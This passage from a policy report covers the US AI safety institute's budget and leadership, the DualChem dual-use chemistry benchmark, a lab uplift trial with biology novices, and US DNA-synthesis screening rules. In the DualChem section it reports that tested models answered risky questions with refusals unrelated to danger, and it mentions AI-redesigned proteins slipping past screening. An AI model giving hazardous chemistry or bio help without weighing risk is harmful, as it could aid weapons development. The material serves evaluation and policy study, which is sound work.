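By then the institute had a small budget and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

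The institute also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on how companies should behave, such as the October practices on AI agents, but only test results can show the public how the companies' models perform.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so the details are uncertain. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closeness to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

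Both could happen. CAISI has $10 million and no permanent director, so it badly needs a backer, and the White House is the most powerful one available. Politics was already involved in 2025, when Lutnick used the announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek report to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

Still, CAISI's later reports included findings that didn't fit that message. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to some attacks. This suggests that the technical staff could report what they found, at least until July 2026. Publishing again would be the obvious way to show that they still can. It makes sense to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret, but it is harder to justify withholding a general finding about whether a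 company's safeguards work.

Outside checks matter more because the administration relies heavily on AI companies. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor their compliance, according to ABC News.

### A new test for chemistry

The institute's most substantial public work on CBRN risks in 2026 is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two agreed to work together in February 2025, before the institute was first renamed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

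Many older safety tests ask a model for something plainly harmful and check whether it refuses. DualChem's questions are ambiguous. They cover topics such as designing and purifying molecules, and the same answer could serve a student or someone with bad intentions. Scale tested more than 30 models, and Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports three main results:

- The models got about 50% of the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%.
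- People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without AI and about 48% with it.
- Models often recognised that a question could have harmful uses but answered it anyway in most cases. Their ratings of how serious the danger was agreed only weakly with those of experts.

The second result directly measures uplift. With AI, the graduates got one and a half times as many answers right as without it. They still scored slightly below the average model working alone, and well below the best one. A person's own knowledge may therefore add little on questions like these, or people may not know when to trust the model.

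Answering an ambiguous question is not a failure in itself, because most people who ask about chemistry have innocent reasons, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that refusals had little to do with risk. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency", according to FedScoop.

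DualChem is a limited measure of weapons risk. The volunteers had chemistry degrees, so their results don't show what a beginner could do. They answered questions but did no laboratory work. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

On 24 November 2026 the institute published draft guidance on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). In the basic method, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do. The result can vary greatly with the choice of people, tasks and models.

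The best example from biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted practical tasks in a laboratory. About half could use AI models, while the others had the internet but no AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

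This is reassuring only up to a point, because those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. When almost everyone fails, a trial of this size can detect only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others.

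DualChem found clear uplift for chemistry graduates in written tests, whereas this trial found no clear uplift for biology novices in the lab. The studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other, but the contrast supports AISI's 2024 caution about what written tests can show.

The trial provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026. CAISI's ratings give a rough idea of how much models have improved since. It rated DeepSeek V4 Pro as about equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as the trial was ending. It rated GPT-5.5, which was available by May 2026, 460 points higher. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds that a model solves a given task, so the odds rose by a factor of 3^(460/200), or about 12, in well under a year.

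Those tasks were in hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, and skill at them may not carry over to coaching a beginner through an experiment. Better models might hardly help if beginners mainly lack manual skill, but they might help a lot if beginners mainly struggle to work out what went wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out, preferably with more people or with tasks that more of them can finish.

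## DNA-synthesis screening under both presidents

A pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that an AI-generated design is only a prediction until someone has made and tested it. Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 study in which researchers recreated the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had bought legally.

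Many suppliers already screened orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that sets screening standards, estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Biden and Trump both used federal research money to push suppliers towards screening, and their policies differ less on this than on reporting by AI companies.

### How a supplier screens an order

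The steps below follow the framework that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published under Biden, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains it in *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*.

1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with the genes of pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. It examines every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, so an order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 overlapping stretches to check. A stretch is a "sequence of concern" if its closest match is a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism has the identical sequence.
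2. **Customer check.** The supplier takes the name, institution and contact details of every customer. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also has to confirm that the institution is genuine, that the customer works there and has a legitimate need for the material, and whether anyone else will receive it.
3. **Decision.** The supplier fills the order if these answers hold up. If not, it refuses and reports the order to the authorities, for example to the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office.
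4. **Record.** The supplier keeps its screening records for at least three years, including its reasons for accepting any customer whose order raised a flag.

The software in the first step only picks out orders that need a closer look. A match is not evidence of bad intent, since vaccine developers also work with dangerous pathogens. Much then depends on how carefully the supplier checks the customer.

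### Biden's framework

OSTP released the framework on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline in Biden's AI order, and revised it that September. It built on voluntary guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had issued in 2023 and added a funding condition. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The same condition applied to buying benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

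Suppliers had no legal duty to comply with the framework, but those that didn't would lose customers with federal grants. Grant recipients originally had to comply from late October 2024, but the September revision gave them until April 2025, according to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

The framework's weak point was self-attestation. To qualify, a supplier signed a statement that it followed the framework, renewed it every year, and promised to tell its federally funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped complying. Suppliers also chose their own screening software, and the government did not test whether it worked, so a supplier with mediocre software could sign in good faith.

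The framework's technical requirements were due to tighten on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to check every stretch of 50 nucleotides instead of 200, screen a customer's orders together, and try to cover dangerous sequences from organisms that the government does not regulate. Makers of benchtop synthesisers would have to build screening into their machines. Checking shorter stretches makes screening more sensitive, but short sequences are more likely to match something by chance, so suppliers would have more false alarms. The delay of two and a half years gave them time to prepare.

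### A replacement fifteen months late

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the screening framework, but the framework remained in place. Funding agencies had already adopted its purchasing condition, which took effect on 26 April as planned.

Nine days later, on 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Most of the order concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or transmissible. The order does not mention AI, but section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace Biden's screening framework.

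Trump's order also called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, repeating three adjectives that OSTP had used under Biden. He added penalties for grant recipients that broke the rules. He asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal if that needed new powers. Both were due within 180 days, by 1 November 2025.

OSTP missed the August deadline. Trump had not cancelled the 2024 rules, but he had said that they would soon change. According to the Arms Control Association, the National Institutes of Health said that it would keep to the 2024 version, while other organisations paused their work on it until they heard more. In *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS's preparedness agency, ASPR, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. As late as July 2026, the Congressional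 Research Service could not determine whether they had done so.

The framework's future had been in doubt for seventeen months when its stricter technical requirements came due in October 2026. This was a poor way to run a security rule, because universities had little reason to build purchasing systems around requirements that might last three months, and suppliers had little reason to pay for better software before they knew the new standard.

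### What the Action Plan added

Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, less than two weeks before OSTP's deadline. Its biosecurity passage presents screening as a response to AI risk, as Biden's order had done, and makes three recommendations.

One of the Action Plan's recommendations is to require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers and synthesis tools with robust screening of sequences and customers. The Plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", a direct and fair criticism of Biden's framework. The requirement would also be broader than Biden's rule, which applied to purchases made with federal life-science funding.

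The Plan also calls for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Otherwise, each supplier judges customers largely on its own information. Sharing could expose commercial secrets, since a list of orders can reveal what a drug company is working on. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Hopkins suggests that an independent body hold the data so that suppliers never see each other's orders. She expects Congress would have to pay for it.

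The last recommendation is that CAISI work with security agencies and research institutions to build and update national security tests of AI models. The Plan doesn't specify which biological dangers the tests should cover. Hopkins would put pandemics first, because dozens of tests for lesser harms would be expensive and hard to sustain. She also thinks CAISI should offer to test a very small number of specialised biological models. Her example is Evo 2, released in February 2025. Training it took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, more than 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked order.

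### The 2026 screening policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The main change is that outsiders will check whether screening works. Two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, detail the new system in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

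| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers spending federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
| Who vouches for the supplier | The supplier itself | The government, using screeners that NIST has verified |
| Sequence check | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
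| Benchtop synthesisers | Makers check buyers; built-in screening from October 2026 | Machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From screeners and suppliers, on timelines that NIST will standardise |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | None specific to screening | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

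NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and verify "screeners", the services that check sequences. To become an "Adherent Supplier", a company has to send its orders through a verified screener, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. HHS will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A grant recipient then only has to buy from a company on the list.

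NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers. This is probably the most valuable part of the policy, because it would expose suppliers that could sign Biden's statement in good faith but have mediocre software.

The 50-nucleotide figures in the table measure slightly different things. Biden's was the length of the stretches that software had to compare within a DNA order, while Trump's is the length at which an order must be screened. The standards that NIST writes will determine much of how sequences are compared.

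Benchtop machines need separate rules because their owners don't order each piece of DNA from a supplier who could refuse to make it. The new policy requires the machine to get authorisation from a verified screener before it starts a job. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties apply to the buyers. Recipients of federal funds must agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, covers false statements only if they are material, so a university that wrongly certifies its compliance could face a fraud case as well as the loss of its grants. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

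### Computer work stays mostly outside the rules

Executive Order 14292 also led to a policy on high-risk life-science research, which the White House released in July 2026, about ten months late. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

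The policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved, such as a country of concern. The Congressional Research Service notes that the screening policy likewise places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers.

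There is a good case for drawing the line at the physical stage, because most computational biology is harmless, many of its designs would never work, and a ban would be hard to enforce on anyone with a computer. But a design tool or a dangerous design can spread to people who have no federal grant to lose, and both policies then depend on someone noticing the threat at the physical stage.

### Can screening keep up with AI?

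Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but AI can propose sequences that are less similar to anything in nature. The Arms Control Association describes a study in which Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins, and screening missed some of the results. The researchers worked with four suppliers to improve the software before publishing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that checks based on lists will probably miss more AI-generated agents over time.

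In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call NSTM-6 a big step towards the goals of their non-profit, Sentinel Bio. One goal is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. But they write that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further work, and that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped.

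That supports NIST's new role, since a central body can update the standard for every verified screener as threats change. It is also a reason not to treat screening as a substitute for testing AI models.

### Money, old machines and private buyers

The system depends on NIST doing its work on time, because no supplier can qualify until NIST has verified a screener, and grant recipients can't comply until enough suppliers have qualified. Yet NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. The October 2027 date looks optimistic, given the earlier fifteen-month delay.

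Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines, and many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. This gap should shrink as the machines wear out, though nobody can say how quickly. Gronvall also notes that synthesis is not the only way to alter a pathogen, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

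The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Trump had asked for a strategy on this point eighteen months earlier, in Executive Order 14292.

Defenders reply that federal money can change the market beyond the people who receive it. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests the effect could also reach foreign companies that want American customers. Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds some of the wording vague but expects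 the policy to make misuse harder.

It does improve on the 2024 framework. But the market argument is weakest for the suppliers that most need a rule, those with only private customers, because they save money by not screening and lose nothing.

### The bills in Congress

A later president could also revise NSTM-6, just as Trump replaced Biden's framework. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" and called for a law. The long delay that followed supports the warning, since uncertainty alone led some organisations to stop work.

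Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are the main candidates for a DNA-synthesis screening law. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. That law would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. For example, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make screening mandatory for all suppliers that sell to US customers and subject them to audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

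Mandatory DNA-synthesis screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June open letter, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies give up little by signing, because the duties would fall on others. The DNA companies' support is more significant because they would bear the costs, though a law would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

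Despite this support, Congress has not yet passed a screening law. Several earlier bills, the first from 2023, were introduced but went no further. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 were still pending in mid-November 2026 and will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. California is considering its own bill, AB 1864, which The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* says seeks similar requirements within the state.
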